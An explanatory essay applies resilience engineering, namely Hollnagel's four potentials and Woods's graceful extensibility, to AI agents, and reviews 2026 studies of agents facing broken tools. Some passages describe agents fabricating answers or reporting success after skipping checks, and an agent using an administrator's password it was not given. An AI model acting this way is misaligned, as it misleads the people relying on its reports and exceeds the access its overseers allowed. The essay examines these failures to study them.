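# Resilience engineering applied to AI agents: monitoring, anticipating, responding, learning and graceful extensibility

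## What are the four resilience potentials, and what is an AI agent?

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety science that studies how organizations and technical systems keep working when conditions change or when events occur that their designers didn't plan for. Most of its research concerns people at work in hospitals, aircraft, ships and, more recently, software companies. Erik Hollnagel, one of its leading theorists, describes four abilities behind resilient performance: responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning. David Woods, another leading theorist, works on graceful extensibility, which is a system's ability to extend its capacity when surprises push it to its limits. The same questions now arise for AI agents, which are language models that pursue tasks over many steps by operating other software.

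### From accident research to Safety-II

Resilience engineering grew out of a disagreement with accident research. Woods and Hollnagel wrote in *Resilience Engineering Concepts*, the prologue to the field's first book, that hindsight has often, perhaps always, dominated efforts to improve safety: after something goes wrong, people try to stop it from happening again. The usual models treated an accident as the end of a chain of causes, like falling dominoes, or as a hazard that passes through holes in several layers of defense. The aviation safety researcher Sidney Dekker argued in *Why we need new accident models* that such mechanical models are poorly suited to "drift into failure", the gradual slide of an otherwise very safe operation toward an accident.

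Resilience entered safety discussions around 2000, according to *From Resilience Engineering to Resilient Performance* (Hollnagel and Nemeth, 2022), and the field held its first symposium in Sweden in 2004. Hollnagel first defined resilience as the ability to keep or regain a stable state after a major mishap or under continuous stress. Within about five years he had widened the definition to a system's ability to adjust its functioning before, during or after changes and disturbances, so that it sustains its required operations in both expected and unexpected conditions. The wider definition covers ordinary working days as well as recovery from disasters.

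Hollnagel also named the old approach to safety "Safety-I" and the new one "Safety-II". *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on healthcare by Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), explains that in Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. The method is to "find and fix" failures by tracing each one to its cause, then removing the cause or putting a barrier in front of it. Safety-II aims for as many things as possible to go right, so its practitioners study how everyday work usually succeeds. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, an investigator who studies only failures ignores the 9,999 in which similar people with similar equipment got an acceptable result. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* argues that those attempts succeed because staff adjust to missing equipment, short staffing and conflicting goals rather than following instructions to the letter. The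 same kind of adjustment occasionally causes an accident, but a manager who eliminated all variation would also prevent much of the success.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, rejects the contrast, replying that "Safety-I" bears little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, offers a systems engineering approach instead. *Safety III* (2026), a later paper under the same title, gives the example of radiation therapy, where engineers already analyze diagnosis, treatment planning and clinical procedures as well as the machine that emits the beam. In a chapter of the volume that Hollnagel and Nemeth edited, Akinori Komatsubara reports a common complaint from site managers that when they encourage workers to be flexible, some workers skip the manual when short of time, and accidents follow. The white paper itself recommends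 combining the two approaches, which seems right, because counting failures is useful but does little to explain successes.

In the white paper, Hollnagel and colleagues argue that technology can run by itself as long as someone has specified its environment completely and nothing varies unexpectedly. Otherwise, people have to handle the variation, which is why they call people "the adaptive solution". That was a fair division between machines and staff in 2015, but a language model complicates it because it can respond to situations that no programmer wrote a rule for. It may still respond poorly or fail to notice that it needs to respond.

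### The four potentials

Each of the four abilities addresses a different time. In Hollnagel (2010), *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, responding addresses "the actual", meaning what is happening now. To respond, an organization must detect an event, recognize it, judge it important enough to act on, know what to do and when, and have the resources to act in time. An emergency department receiving casualties from a bus crash needs all of these, since spare beds won't help if nobody declares a major incident.

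Monitoring means watching for "the critical", which is anything that may soon affect the organization's ability to carry on with its current work. The organization has to watch both its own performance and its surroundings, and it needs leading indicators, signs that reliably precede an event. For the emergency department, a growing number of patients waiting for a ward bed could be one. Last month's injury count is a lagging indicator, because staff know it only after the injuries have happened. Hollnagel warns that people who don't understand well how their organization functions tend to pick indicators by loose association and may end up tracking a spurious correlation.

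Anticipation means looking beyond current operations to "the potential", such as new legislation, new technology or a change in what customers want. Hollnagel distinguishes it from ordinary risk assessment, which identifies what could break, because anticipating also involves considering how demands and resources might change. To do that, an organization needs some model of itself and its environment. It also needs to accept that it may be wrong. Preparing for an event that never comes wastes effort, as Hollnagel notes in *Resilience Engineering*, an introduction to the field, but waiting for certainty can make the eventual response larger and more expensive.

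Learning deals with "the factual", meaning what has already happened, and Hollnagel judges it by whether behavior changes. If behavior stays the same, probably nobody has learned anything, and if it changes in the wrong direction, people have learned the wrong lesson. Filling a database with accident reports does not count as learning. Learning requires frequent opportunities, events similar enough to compare, and a way to confirm that people have retained the lesson. Rare disasters seldom meet these conditions, so Hollnagel wants organizations to learn also from successes and near-misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), which are far more common.

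A system that lacks any one of these abilities is not resilient, even if it excels at the others, according to Hollnagel's (2010) lecture slides, *Resilience Engineering*. A system that can only monitor and respond is surprised by every event, and survives as long as it can finish one response before the next must begin. Learning lets it correct what it watches for and what it does. Anticipation lets it prepare before there is anything to respond to and, at the highest level, foresee how the world will react to its own changes. The right balance varies by organization, since a fire brigade depends mostly on responding, while anticipation may matter just as much for a sales organization.

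This claim is more a definition than a finding. In *Resilience Engineering*, a review of the field's first twenty years, Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) point out that Hollnagel based the model on pragmatic reasoning, not empirical data, and later saw a need to add potentials such as planning and communicating. So four may not be the right number. Hollnagel also concedes that there is less need to learn in a more stable environment. A missing ability may therefore do little harm for years, until conditions change.

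He also argues that a resilient organization must be safe, because nothing can succeed and fail at once, so if more things go right, fewer go wrong. That holds when the total amount of work stays the same, but if a company doubles the number of tasks it gives to software, successes and failures can both rise.

### Why "potentials", and how the grid rates them

Hollnagel first wrote of abilities and later preferred the word potentials, because he regards resilience as something a system does, not something it has. A hospital has its beds even on a quiet afternoon, but its resilience exists only in how it performs. Beforehand, an assessor can only check whether the conditions for good performance are in place. Hollnagel cautions in *RAG*, a chapter of his 2018 book *Safety-II in Practice*, that an organization may still fail to realize a potential when the need arises. For example, a well-trained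 fire crew may be out on another call.

The Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG) is Hollnagel's method for rating the four potentials. It has a set of questions for each potential and a six-step scale: excellent, satisfactory, acceptable, unacceptable, deficient and missing. "Acceptable" means that the system meets the nominal criteria for an item, and "missing" means that it has no capability for that item. Assessors rate how the organization typically works, not its latest accident, and usually draw the results as a radar chart. They repeat the assessment because each chart shows the ratings at only one point in time.

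Hollnagel's questions on responding include which events the system has a prepared response for and how people chose those events. They also cover what threshold triggers a response, how fast full capability becomes available, how long the system can sustain it, and what the rule is for returning to normal. Hollnagel intends the questions as a starting point that assessors rewrite for each organization. For an AI agent that looks after a database, the events might include a full disk, a failed backup and two jobs blocking each other, and the threshold might be the delay at which the agent must stop work and call a person.

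Researchers have adapted the grid to several settings. Chuang, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement of resilience potential*, translated it into Chinese for emergency departments and revised the questions until they judged its validity satisfactory. Safi, Thude and colleagues (2022), in *The resilient potential behaviours in an Internal Medicine Department*, used interviews to write questions for a Danish hospital department, then put them through two rounds of expert review. According to *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare*, a review of such studies, assessors usually do not use the ratings to rank organizations, because the questions differ from place to place.

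The evidence can be thin, as a trial at an Australian trucking company shows. *Measuring Resilience Potentials* (2020) describes a survey of 29 questions, each answered yes, no or unknown, that was given to 26 middle managers and supervisors and returned by 15. Yes answers made up 83.3% for learning, 77% for responding, 52.9% for anticipating and 41.3% for monitoring, where another 57.8% were "unknown". The researchers concluded that the grid gives meaningful information. It did show the company that its managers either knew little about how it monitors itself or did not understand the questions. But the survey recorded what 15 people believed about their company's practices, and did not test whether high scores go with better performance when something unexpected happens.

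Anderson, Ross and colleagues, in *Defining adaptive capacity in healthcare*, raise a more basic objection, that the potentials are under-specified. They describe a clinician who has seen many similar patients and expects this one to need a certain therapy by the afternoon. It is unclear whether such routine foresight counts as anticipation or whether Hollnagel means something that happens across a whole organization. Two researchers could answer differently, study different things, and both report on "anticipation". Anderson, Ross and colleagues add that most of the evidence for the potentials' importance comes from emergency departments. Definitions are also a problem in resilience research generally. Vert and Sharpanskykh (2026), in *The Resilience of Complex Sociotechnical Systems*, found 484 conceptualizations of resilience in 88 review papers. They argue that many of these fit together,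 but report no consensus on how to measure or improve resilience.

The potentials are still useful as a list of questions that an evaluator might otherwise forget to ask, but they work poorly as a score. Anyone who applies them to a new kind of system has to say what would count as an instance of each.

### What an agent consists of

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model's behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets during training and that ordinary use does not change. It also depends on the context window, a limited stretch of text that holds the model's instructions, the user's request and the record of the work so far.

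The model writes out requests to use tools, such as a database query, because it cannot open a file or change a database by itself. The software around the model carries out each request and adds the result to the context window, where the model reads it and writes its next request. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished, or until a limit or a person stops it. An episode is one such run, from instruction to stop. If the record outgrows the window during a long episode, the software has to cut or summarize the older parts, and a warning that the model read three hours earlier can disappear.

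When the episode ends, the model can no longer access its record. The next episode begins with the same weights and an empty record, unless the agent has an external memory, meaning files or a database that it can write to in one episode and read in another. A lesson outlasts the episode only if it is stored in that memory, added to the instructions or software that people maintain, or trained into the weights.

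In late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work alone or in large teams. On more varied professional work, they still do worse than a competent human more often than not.

### Which unit is being judged?

Hollnagel's definitions refer to "a system" without saying where its boundary lies, which is an old problem in the field. *Images Of Resilience*, by Van der Vorm, Van der Beek and colleagues, asks whether the grid applies at several levels of an organization. Anderson and colleagues use a scheme from Carl Macrae that sorts resilience by scale. In surgery, for example, a team deals with an emergency during an operation, people redesign the surgical checklist over a longer period, and a whole industry changes how it inspects and regulates surgery over a longer period still. Events at one level can help or hinder adaptation at another.

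For an AI agent, "the system" could mean at least four things: the model in one episode, the agent together with its memory, the deployed system including the people around it, or the developer that trains the model. For example, an online retailer might have an agent maintain its order database. Each night the agent removes duplicate records, archives old orders and speeds up slow queries. One evening a clean-up job locks the table of orders, and customers cannot pay. The table shows what each of these four systems might do about it if things go reasonably well.

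| Unit | Respond | Monitor | Anticipate | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in one episode | Reads the error messages, cancels the job and retries in small batches | Has only what its tools return during the run | Can check the size of the table before it starts | Takes more care until the episode ends |
| Agent with its memory | Looks up how it cleared an earlier lock | Compares tonight's running times with stored ones | Expects trouble on tables that its notes mention | Saves a note, which helps if a later episode reads it |
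| Deployed system with its people | An engineer stops the agent or repairs the data from a backup | Failed payments set off an alert | Sales staff mention Friday's promotion, and the engineer moves the job | The team changes the agent's schedule and permissions |
| Developer | Cannot repair the retailer's data, but can withdraw a faulty model version | Can spot patterns across customers, where it has access to their records | Can test new versions on similar jobs before release | Trains later versions differently, perhaps months afterward |

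Whether "the AI" can learn from the locked table depends on what "the AI" refers to. The model alone keeps nothing after the episode ends. An agent with a memory can keep a lesson, including a false one. If it wrongly attributes the problem to a network fault and saves that explanation, every later episode starts from the mistake, which is a literal example of Hollnagel's wrong lesson. The developer may learn a great deal from thousands of customers, but this retailer may wait months for any benefit.

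It is harder to say where anticipation comes from. The database doesn't show that a promotion is planned for Friday. The engineer knows because a colleague in sales said so. An agent with access to the company calendar might know too, but only if someone had entered the promotion there and the agent had a reason to look.

The deployed system will usually earn the best ratings of the four, but these ratings are easy to misread. Suppose the retailer fills in Hollnagel's grid, rates the system's anticipation as satisfactory, and concludes that the agent needs less supervision. The engineer may have done all the anticipating. The retailer could check by removing one part of the system and rating what remains. If anticipation drops to "missing" in the week that the engineer is on leave, the agent was not supplying it.

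## What is graceful extensibility, and how would it show in an agent?

Assessors who use Hollnagel's grid list the events for which an organization has a prepared response. David Woods is more concerned with events that nobody listed. He calls a system brittle if its performance collapses suddenly when such an event pushes it past its limits. The opposite of brittleness is graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch at those limits. The name draws on software engineering, where a program is extensible if programmers can add functions later without rebuilding it. In 2018 Woods developed the idea into a theory of ten "proto-theorems", general statements he proposed for others to test.

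### Range, saturation and capacity for maneuver

The theory assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Designers often fail to take these obvious-sounding assumptions into account, according to Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), a blog post on Woods's work. Finite resources limit the range of situations any system can handle, and constant change means that some events will eventually fall outside that range. The second conclusion doesn't strictly follow, since a machine in a sealed room might never meet such an event, but few working systems are that well protected.

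Woods calls anything that adjusts its own behavior to pursue goals a "unit of adaptive behavior". A nurse is one, and so are the nurse's ward and hospital. Each unit has a range of adaptive behavior, which is the set of disturbances it can handle, and a boundary where that range ends. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods describes the boundary as a transition zone that may be sharp or blurred and that moves over time. People who run a system tend to be overconfident about where its boundary lies.

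Capacity for maneuver is the part of a unit's range that is still available for what comes next. A unit reaches saturation when responding to current demands has used up that capacity. The risk of saturation depends on how much capacity remains relative to what current and upcoming demands will require. An intensive care unit with two free beds runs little risk on a quiet night but a high risk on a morning when surgeons have scheduled three major operations.

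In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods focuses on "model surprise", when an event exposes a mismatch between the world and the assumptions that a unit works by. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, physicians were supposed to respond aggressively to low blood oxygen under existing guidelines. They had to learn that this could be an overreaction, which better statistics on known diseases would not have shown, and they quickly formed informal networks to compare treatments. Woods is less concerned with how badly people estimate the frequency of rare events, which he illustrates with the "one-in-500-year" flood that Houston had three years in a row.

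### The ten proto-theorems

Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021), in *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, reproduce all ten statements and divide them, as Woods does, into three groups.

The first group is about managing the risk of saturation. Every unit's range has bounds, and events will fall outside them, so every unit needs a way to extend its range when demands threaten to exhaust it. Woods adds that staying in control takes more effort as capacity for maneuver shrinks. He also holds that a unit's performance well inside its range is separate from its performance at the edge. If he is right, an agent's average score on ordinary tasks is poor evidence of how it will behave on a task outside its range.

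The second group is about networks. No unit has enough range to manage the risk of saturation alone. Its neighbors can add to its capacity or reduce it, depending on how they act when it comes under strain. Units also put pressure on one another just by pursuing their own goals, which changes the trade-offs each faces. For example, a hospital ward that refuses new patients to protect its own staff leaves those patients in the emergency department.

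The third group, "outmaneuvering constraints", contains four statements. First, units need base capacity for work far from saturation and extended capacity for work near it, and resources spent on one are not available for the other. Second, every unit has a local position, and no position in the network gives a view of everything. Third, each viewpoint reveals some things and hides others, so units have to compare viewpoints. Fourth, a unit's picture of its own and others' capacity is always somewhat wrong. Units tend to underestimate demands and overestimate what they can handle, so they have to keep checking.

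Because base and extended capacity trade off, a system can become more brittle while its performance improves. A hospital that keeps every bed full looks efficient, but it has no beds for the injured after a bus crash. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) cites work by Carlson and Doyle on systems that withstand the disturbances their designers planned for but are fragile to unexpected ones. He argues that as such systems grow larger and more interdependent, their average performance rises, but so does the proportion of failures that are large.

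### Why a unit needs its neighbors

The argument for neighbors follows from the two assumptions. A unit's finite reserves cannot cover every possible event, and adding to them would take resources from its daily work. Units need fewer resources overall if each keeps some spare capacity and lends it to whichever one is in trouble.

Woods's example in the Increment interview is an emergency room after a mass-casualty event. The emergency room can adapt by itself up to a point, but after that it needs staff from other departments, more space and faster access to diagnostic centers. Those departments have to recognize that the emergency room is close to saturation and be ready to act before it gets there. Woods calls the underlying commitment reciprocity, which means that one unit gives up some of its limited resources now and trusts that others will do the same for it later. A manager who judges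 each department only by its own targets weakens that commitment, because helping another department makes the helper's figures worse.

But borrowing does not remove the problem, because the hospital as a whole also has finite resources, and a pandemic can saturate every hospital in a region at once. Neighbors help most when their troubles come at different times and have different causes. A team of agents may not meet this condition, since ten copies of the same model could all misread a message in the same way or wait for the same engineer.

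### What graceful extensibility is not

*Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts researchers' uses of the word resilience into rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. Rebound means returning to a previous state after a disruption. Robustness means continuing to work despite disturbances that the system's designers understand. Sustained adaptability is the ability of a network architecture to keep adapting over many cycles of change.

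If the retailer's database crashes and its agent restores last night's backup, that is rebound. If the agent's software retries a query whenever the network drops, that is robustness, because someone expected networks to drop. Graceful extensibility would show when a problem arises that neither the backup nor the retry rule can fix, for example if a supplier started reusing old product numbers, so that valid orders pointed to the wrong goods.

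Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) describes this situation in software operations. When a failure is completely new, the operators have to improvise a response, then change the system so that it works again. This ability belongs to the software and operators together, since the software by itself would have stayed broken. Woods, in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, considers it usual for people in some roles to make up for the brittleness of automation in this way.

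Graceful extensibility requires more than graceful degradation. *System Resilience*, an entry in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, defines graceful degradation as the ability to "transition to desirable states when damaged". An online shop that switches to a read-only catalog when its payment service fails degrades gracefully. Its designers anticipated the failure and chose the fallback in advance, and Woods accordingly mentions a "gracefully degrading mode" when discussing robustness to known threats. By contrast, Woods describes extending performance as a move into a new way of working, with "new resources, responses, relationships, and priorities".

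The two are not always easy to distinguish, since a unit that drops a minor goal to save a major one is both doing less and reprioritizing. A reasonable test is whether the unit reorganized its work around the surprise or just got less out of its existing method. The ability to reorganize also has to exist before the surprise. NASA's mission controllers constantly practiced handling anomalies to rehearse their teamwork, even though they expected the next anomaly to match nothing they had practiced.

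### What an agent can run out of

An agent has finite resources, most of which belong to someone else. The tokens in the table are the chunks of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes.

| Resource | How an agent saturates it | Who could extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The record of the episode fills the window | A second agent with an empty window |
| Token budget | The agent reaches its spending limit partway through the task | The person who pays for the tokens |
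| Time | The deadline arrives before the agent finishes | Whoever is waiting for the result |
| Permissions | The only remaining fix requires access that the agent lacks | An administrator |
| People's attention | Requests for approval pile up unanswered | A colleague who takes over some of the requests |

In this invented example, an agent is converting a shop's customer records to a new format. It has 50,000 tokens left in its 200,000-token context window. The rest of its plan needs 30,000, which leaves 20,000 for anything unexpected. Then the agent discovers that half of the old addresses follow an undocumented convention, and sorting them out will take 40,000 tokens.

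Margin before the surprise: 50,000 − 30,000 = 20,000 tokens

Margin after the surprise: 50,000 − (30,000 + 40,000) = −20,000 tokens

The agent is 20,000 tokens short, even though a quarter of its window is still empty. A gauge that shows only free space would not reveal the shortfall, because the risk of saturation also depends on what the agent still has to do.

The agent could stretch by dropping a goal. If 22,000 of the 30,000 planned tokens were for writing documentation, the remaining work would need 48,000 tokens without it and would just fit. The agent could also ask for resources by having a second agent sort out the addresses in its own window. If the instructions and the answer use 4,000 of the first agent's tokens, it needs 34,000 and has 16,000 to spare. Or it could hand over the whole job to an engineer, along with an account of what it has finished and found. That account might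 take 5,000 tokens, so an agent that waits until only 2,000 remain can no longer write it.

A gradual decline in the quality of an agent's work isn't by itself evidence of graceful extensibility. An agent that fails slowly might check a sample of addresses instead of all of them, then skip some tests, then run out of space with the database half converted. The quality of its work might decline smoothly, but the agent would have brought in nothing new, and the shop would be left with a database in two formats.

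An agent can stretch in ways that are worse than stopping. Dropping the documentation and telling the shop is defensible, but dropping the check for lost records and reporting success saves tokens while leaving the shop unaware that records may be missing. An agent that finds an administrator's password and uses it also extends what it can do, but without authorization. Woods warns of a similar danger among people, whose initiative without direction can "run too wide" and set units working against each other. Any measure of extensibility in agents therefore has to include the effects on everyone else.

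A real agent does not know beforehand that the surprise will use 40,000 tokens, and its estimate of 30,000 for the remaining plan may also be wrong.

### Agents under accumulating challenge

In 2026, two groups of researchers tried to measure resilience in agents directly. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, 2026) studied how agents' plans change as problems pile up. Its twelve healthcare tasks, such as registering patients in an emergency department and monitoring sleepers overnight, came from earlier work with hospital staff and other stakeholders. Each task had a light, a medium and a heavy phase. Every phase added a technical problem, a problem with the person being served and an operational problem such as short staffing, while the earlier problems stayed unresolved. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each ran every task five times, which gave 120 trajectories.

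In each phase, the model wrote a plan of action and an assessment of the situation. Under light challenge, 104 of the 120 plans contained a fallback that still advanced the original task, such as a retry or another tool, compared with 31 under heavy challenge. Plans that changed, suspended or replaced the task rose from 5 to 115. The number of plans that left the core of the task to a human rose from 0 under light challenge to 54 under medium and 88 under heavy. The models also stated their own limits more often, in 34 plans under heavy challenge compared with 8 under light.

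Changing priorities and calling on neighbors is much closer to what Woods means by graceful extensibility than a success rate is. All 120 heavy-phase plans sought human support, but only 62 directed a concrete request to an identifiable role or team. A request such as "alert staff" gives no particular nurse a reason to come. In 49 heavy-phase plans, the agent also went beyond its assigned role. In an example from an earlier phase, a registration agent told a patient with a bleeding hand to keep firm pressure on the bandage. That might be sensible in an emergency, or it might be medical advice that a clerk shouldn't give. The researchers coded only whether an agent went beyond its role, not whether doing so was appropriate.

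Bai and colleagues wrote the later phases so that the agents had less control and fewer ways to recover, so a shift toward human help may simply mean that the agents read the script correctly. The agents used no real tools and their plans had no consequences, so the results can't show whether a nurse would have been free, whether the request would have reached anyone in time, or which other patient would have waited longer. The study therefore measured the agents' stated willingness to stretch, but Woods's concept also requires that performance actually extends.

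### Household agents under stress

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) reports tests in which embodied agents, which control a body such as a household robot, acted in a simulator. The researchers compared ten methods for running the agents on 400 household tasks, including finding and carrying objects. They altered the physical surroundings and the wording of instructions, then measured how much extra work an agent needed to recover, how stable its behavior was, and how much stress it could tolerate.

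The last of these, "stress capacity", is their measure of graceful extensibility. Stress runs from 0 to 1. At each level, the researchers compare task progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and rule violations with minimum standards, and express each comparison as a ratio where 1 means just acceptable. The margin is the average of a set number of the lowest ratios, minus 1. For example, if they average the two lowest ratios and these are 0.9 and 1.2, the margin is 0.05. Stress capacity is the highest stress level at which the margin is zero or more.

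The results show large differences between methods that success rates don't capture. Reflexion and CoPAL completed almost the same share of tasks, 56.3% and 55.8%, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high. Stress capacity ranged from 0.21 for AgentEvolver to 0.85 for CoPAL, and it did not closely track success rate either. CycleVLA succeeded at only 22.2% of tasks and had a stress capacity of 0.72, while SMART-LLM succeeded at 55.7% and had 0.40. This may be partly because the formula for stress capacity takes the highest level at which an agent is acceptable and ignores any dip below the standard at lower levels.

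The researchers define graceful extensibility as a gradual, predictable decline once stress exceeds an agent's capacity, but this describes graceful degradation. Their stress capacity metric is a useful measure of robustness because it shows how much stress an agent can handle from disturbances they chose in advance. It does not record whether an agent that reached its limit found a new resource, asked for help or changed its goals.

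One of their experiments comes closer. They added a monitor that detects when an agent is waiting or repeating itself without progress, then prompts it to do something productive or stop. In the stress tests, the completion score rose from 0.833 to 0.917, but recovery cost rose from 36.70 to 99.59. This fits Woods's claim that performance near the boundary involves a trade-off. A more informative test would give agents a surprise that exceeds their own resources, with and without a neighbor to turn to, and also measure the burden on the neighbor.

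### A test on the railway

A more basic objection is that the theory is hard to test. Moerman and colleagues made what they call a first attempt to test it, using the Fyra V250, a high-speed train between the Netherlands and Belgium. The service opened on December 9, 2012, after more than eleven years of preparation. The operators withdrew every train on January 17, 2013, after one lost a base plate because of ice and others kept breaking down. The existing Benelux line had closed in the meantime, so there was no fallback.

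The researchers collected 430 pieces of evidence from reports, videos, internal memos and a parliamentary inquiry, and kept 176. They compared the evidence with the 24 statements that make up the ten proto-theorems and found that 21 matched. For example, the contractor did not share everything it knew about defects, and the partners were too optimistic at every stage, as Woods would predict.

The three statements that did not match are more revealing because they concern the theory's central quantities. Moerman and colleagues could not find capacity for maneuver in the case, and explain that it "currently lacks measurability". They also found no evidence that anyone treated risk as a matter of how much capacity remained, and none for the distinction between base and extended capacity. They still recommend capacity for maneuver as a performance indicator, but give no formula for it.

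The 21 matches are weaker support than they look because the researchers chose the case as a known failure, one person did all the coding, and they didn't compare the evidence with a rival theory. Some of the statements are also so general that it is hard to imagine a large project contradicting them. For example, "All units have bounds on their adaptive capacity" would also match a successful railway. The reasoning can also become circular if an analyst concludes that a system had enough extensibility because it survived, or too little because it collapsed. Avoiding this requires measuring the capacity before the surprise arrives.

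Agents may be better subjects for such a test than railways. Software can count an agent's remaining tokens, time and permissions, and researchers can run the same episode many times from the same point. They could keep the model and the surprise fixed, vary only the reserve or the access to a neighbor, and predict which runs will collapse. If the reserve made no difference, Woods's account would be wrong for that kind of agent. Measuring the attention of the engineer who answers the agent's requests would be much harder.

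## Can agents respond when a task goes wrong?

To respond when a task goes wrong, an agent must at least recognize the problem, choose or invent a response, have the means and authority to carry it out, act in time, and know when to stop. The response may fail if any one of these is missing. Suppose a retailer's payment service fails and the retailer's agent quickly finds another that works. The agent still cannot use it without permission, and if it has permission but doesn't stop to check which payments already went through, it may charge customers twice.

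Some responses are set before a task goes wrong, such as a programmer's rule to retry a failed request three times. An agent improvises when its model works out a response during the episode. The two can be hard to distinguish, because a model's training text describes many timeouts, so retrying after one is hardly new. A fair test is whether anyone specified the response for this agent in advance.

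### How an agent finds another way

Suppose an agent has to collect yesterday's sales figures from a web address, and the server returns an error because the address doesn't exist. The error message enters the context window like any other result, so the model can respond to it, perhaps by requesting a list of valid addresses and trying the one that looks right. A fixed script would halt at the same error until a programmer repaired it. Adding a retry rule to the script wouldn't help, because it would keep requesting the same wrong address.

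*Agency is the New Resilience*, an essay from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, argues that this ability to find another way is itself a form of resilience. Programmers already protect software from unreliable networks with time limits, retries and circuit breakers, which stop sending requests to a service that keeps failing. The essay describes how agents can respond more flexibly by rewriting a rejected request to fit a changed interface, searching for a file that has moved, or taking the information they need from a reply that is technically an error.

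The argument works well for the moved sales figures. But GitHub Next also expects agents to "take a reasonable next step" whatever happens, within the limits people set, and offers no measurements to support this. Each of the three techniques starts from a visible obstacle. An agent has no reason to look for another way if the old address still works but returns last year's figures.

### Broken tools, with and without an error message

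Researchers test how agents respond to failures through fault injection: they deliberately break a tool during a task and record what the agent does next. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In some trials a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a renamed parameter, each time with an error message. In others it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so the 58.8% probably includes some false alarms.

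An agent that misses a fault may confidently report a wrong result. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents real files and databases, injected faults, and graded 2,100 runs against the known answers. Depending on the model, the agents answered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 6% to 26%. In one case a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs with partial results like this, and in 15.3% of runs where the operating system denied permission to read a file. In 78.1% of the permission-denied runs, the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no answer.

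In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) also varied how long the fault lasted. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 tasks. They counted an agent as recovering if it retried after a temporary fault, switched to another route, or stopped when no route remained. The table shows average recovery when the instructions warned the models that tools might fail and suggested what to do.

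| What the tool returns | Fault passes after one call | Fault lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 81% | 38% |
| A plausible wrong result | 28% | 18% |

When a temporary fault comes with an error message, the agent only has to try again. When a fault persists, the agent has to find another approach or decide to stop, and the models did this less than 40% of the time even when they could read the error. They were much worse at finding another approach, the ability GitHub Next praises, than at retrying.

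Making models larger does not by itself solve the problem of poor recovery. Among the six open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues compared, each tenfold increase in size went with 17.9 percentage points more success on undisturbed tasks but only 4.9 points more recovery. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a mix of faults based on problem reports from 1,774 open-source tool projects. Task-completion scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters kept no greater share of its normal score than one with 20 billion. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and broken tools lowered success in 69 of the 70 combinations.

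These tests were harsh, because Chen and colleagues gave most tool calls a 40% chance of going wrong, up to a limit, and most of the faults that Iannillo and colleagues injected never cleared. None of the experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, so current recovery rates may be higher.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps agents respond when a task goes wrong. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in writing before acting, fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But Kraishan found that models built for extended reasoning detected fewer faults than their standard counterparts, by 9.3 points, though they changed course more often and recovered about as often. These results can both be true, since the first experiment removed reasoning from the same models and the second compared models with different training.

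A fault does not cause every failure that follows it. When Kraishan had a model do a task twice with working tools, the two final states matched in only 63.3% of cases. Of the four faults, only a missing tool clearly pushed recovery below that level, to 39.9%. *SSCBench* (2026) also points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though later tool calls revealed the error in only one of them. A low recovery rate may therefore include both agents that ignored evidence of the error and agents that never had any.

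Even a retry that looks sensible can do damage. If the connection drops just after an agent updates a record, the agent doesn't know whether the update happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed recorded model requests through several versions of the surrounding software and interrupted them. In 200 such cases, the simpler versions repeated the action 117 times. A fuller version, which kept a log, gave each action an identifier that the target system could recognize, and checked the target after a crash, never repeated it. With the check switched off, this version still repeated nothing, but in all 100 crashes that followed an update it could not tell whether the update had gone through. A model cannot easily create such a log after the connection has dropped.

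### AIR, a prepared response to incidents

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes Agent Incident Response, a system of prepared responses for agents. Each rule has a trigger that names a tool, and a check and a remedy written in ordinary English. In one rule for a simulated household robot, the trigger is the pouring action, the check is whether the robot has poured liquid onto an electrical appliance, and the remedy is to turn the appliance off and clean up the spill.

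After each tool call, AIR selects the rules whose trigger matches that tool. The agent's own model then inspects the agent's environment to check whether the incident a rule describes has happened. If it has, the agent follows that rule's remedy, first to contain the harm and then to restore a safe state, and abandons the original task. Finally, the model writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in later episodes before the agent acts on them.

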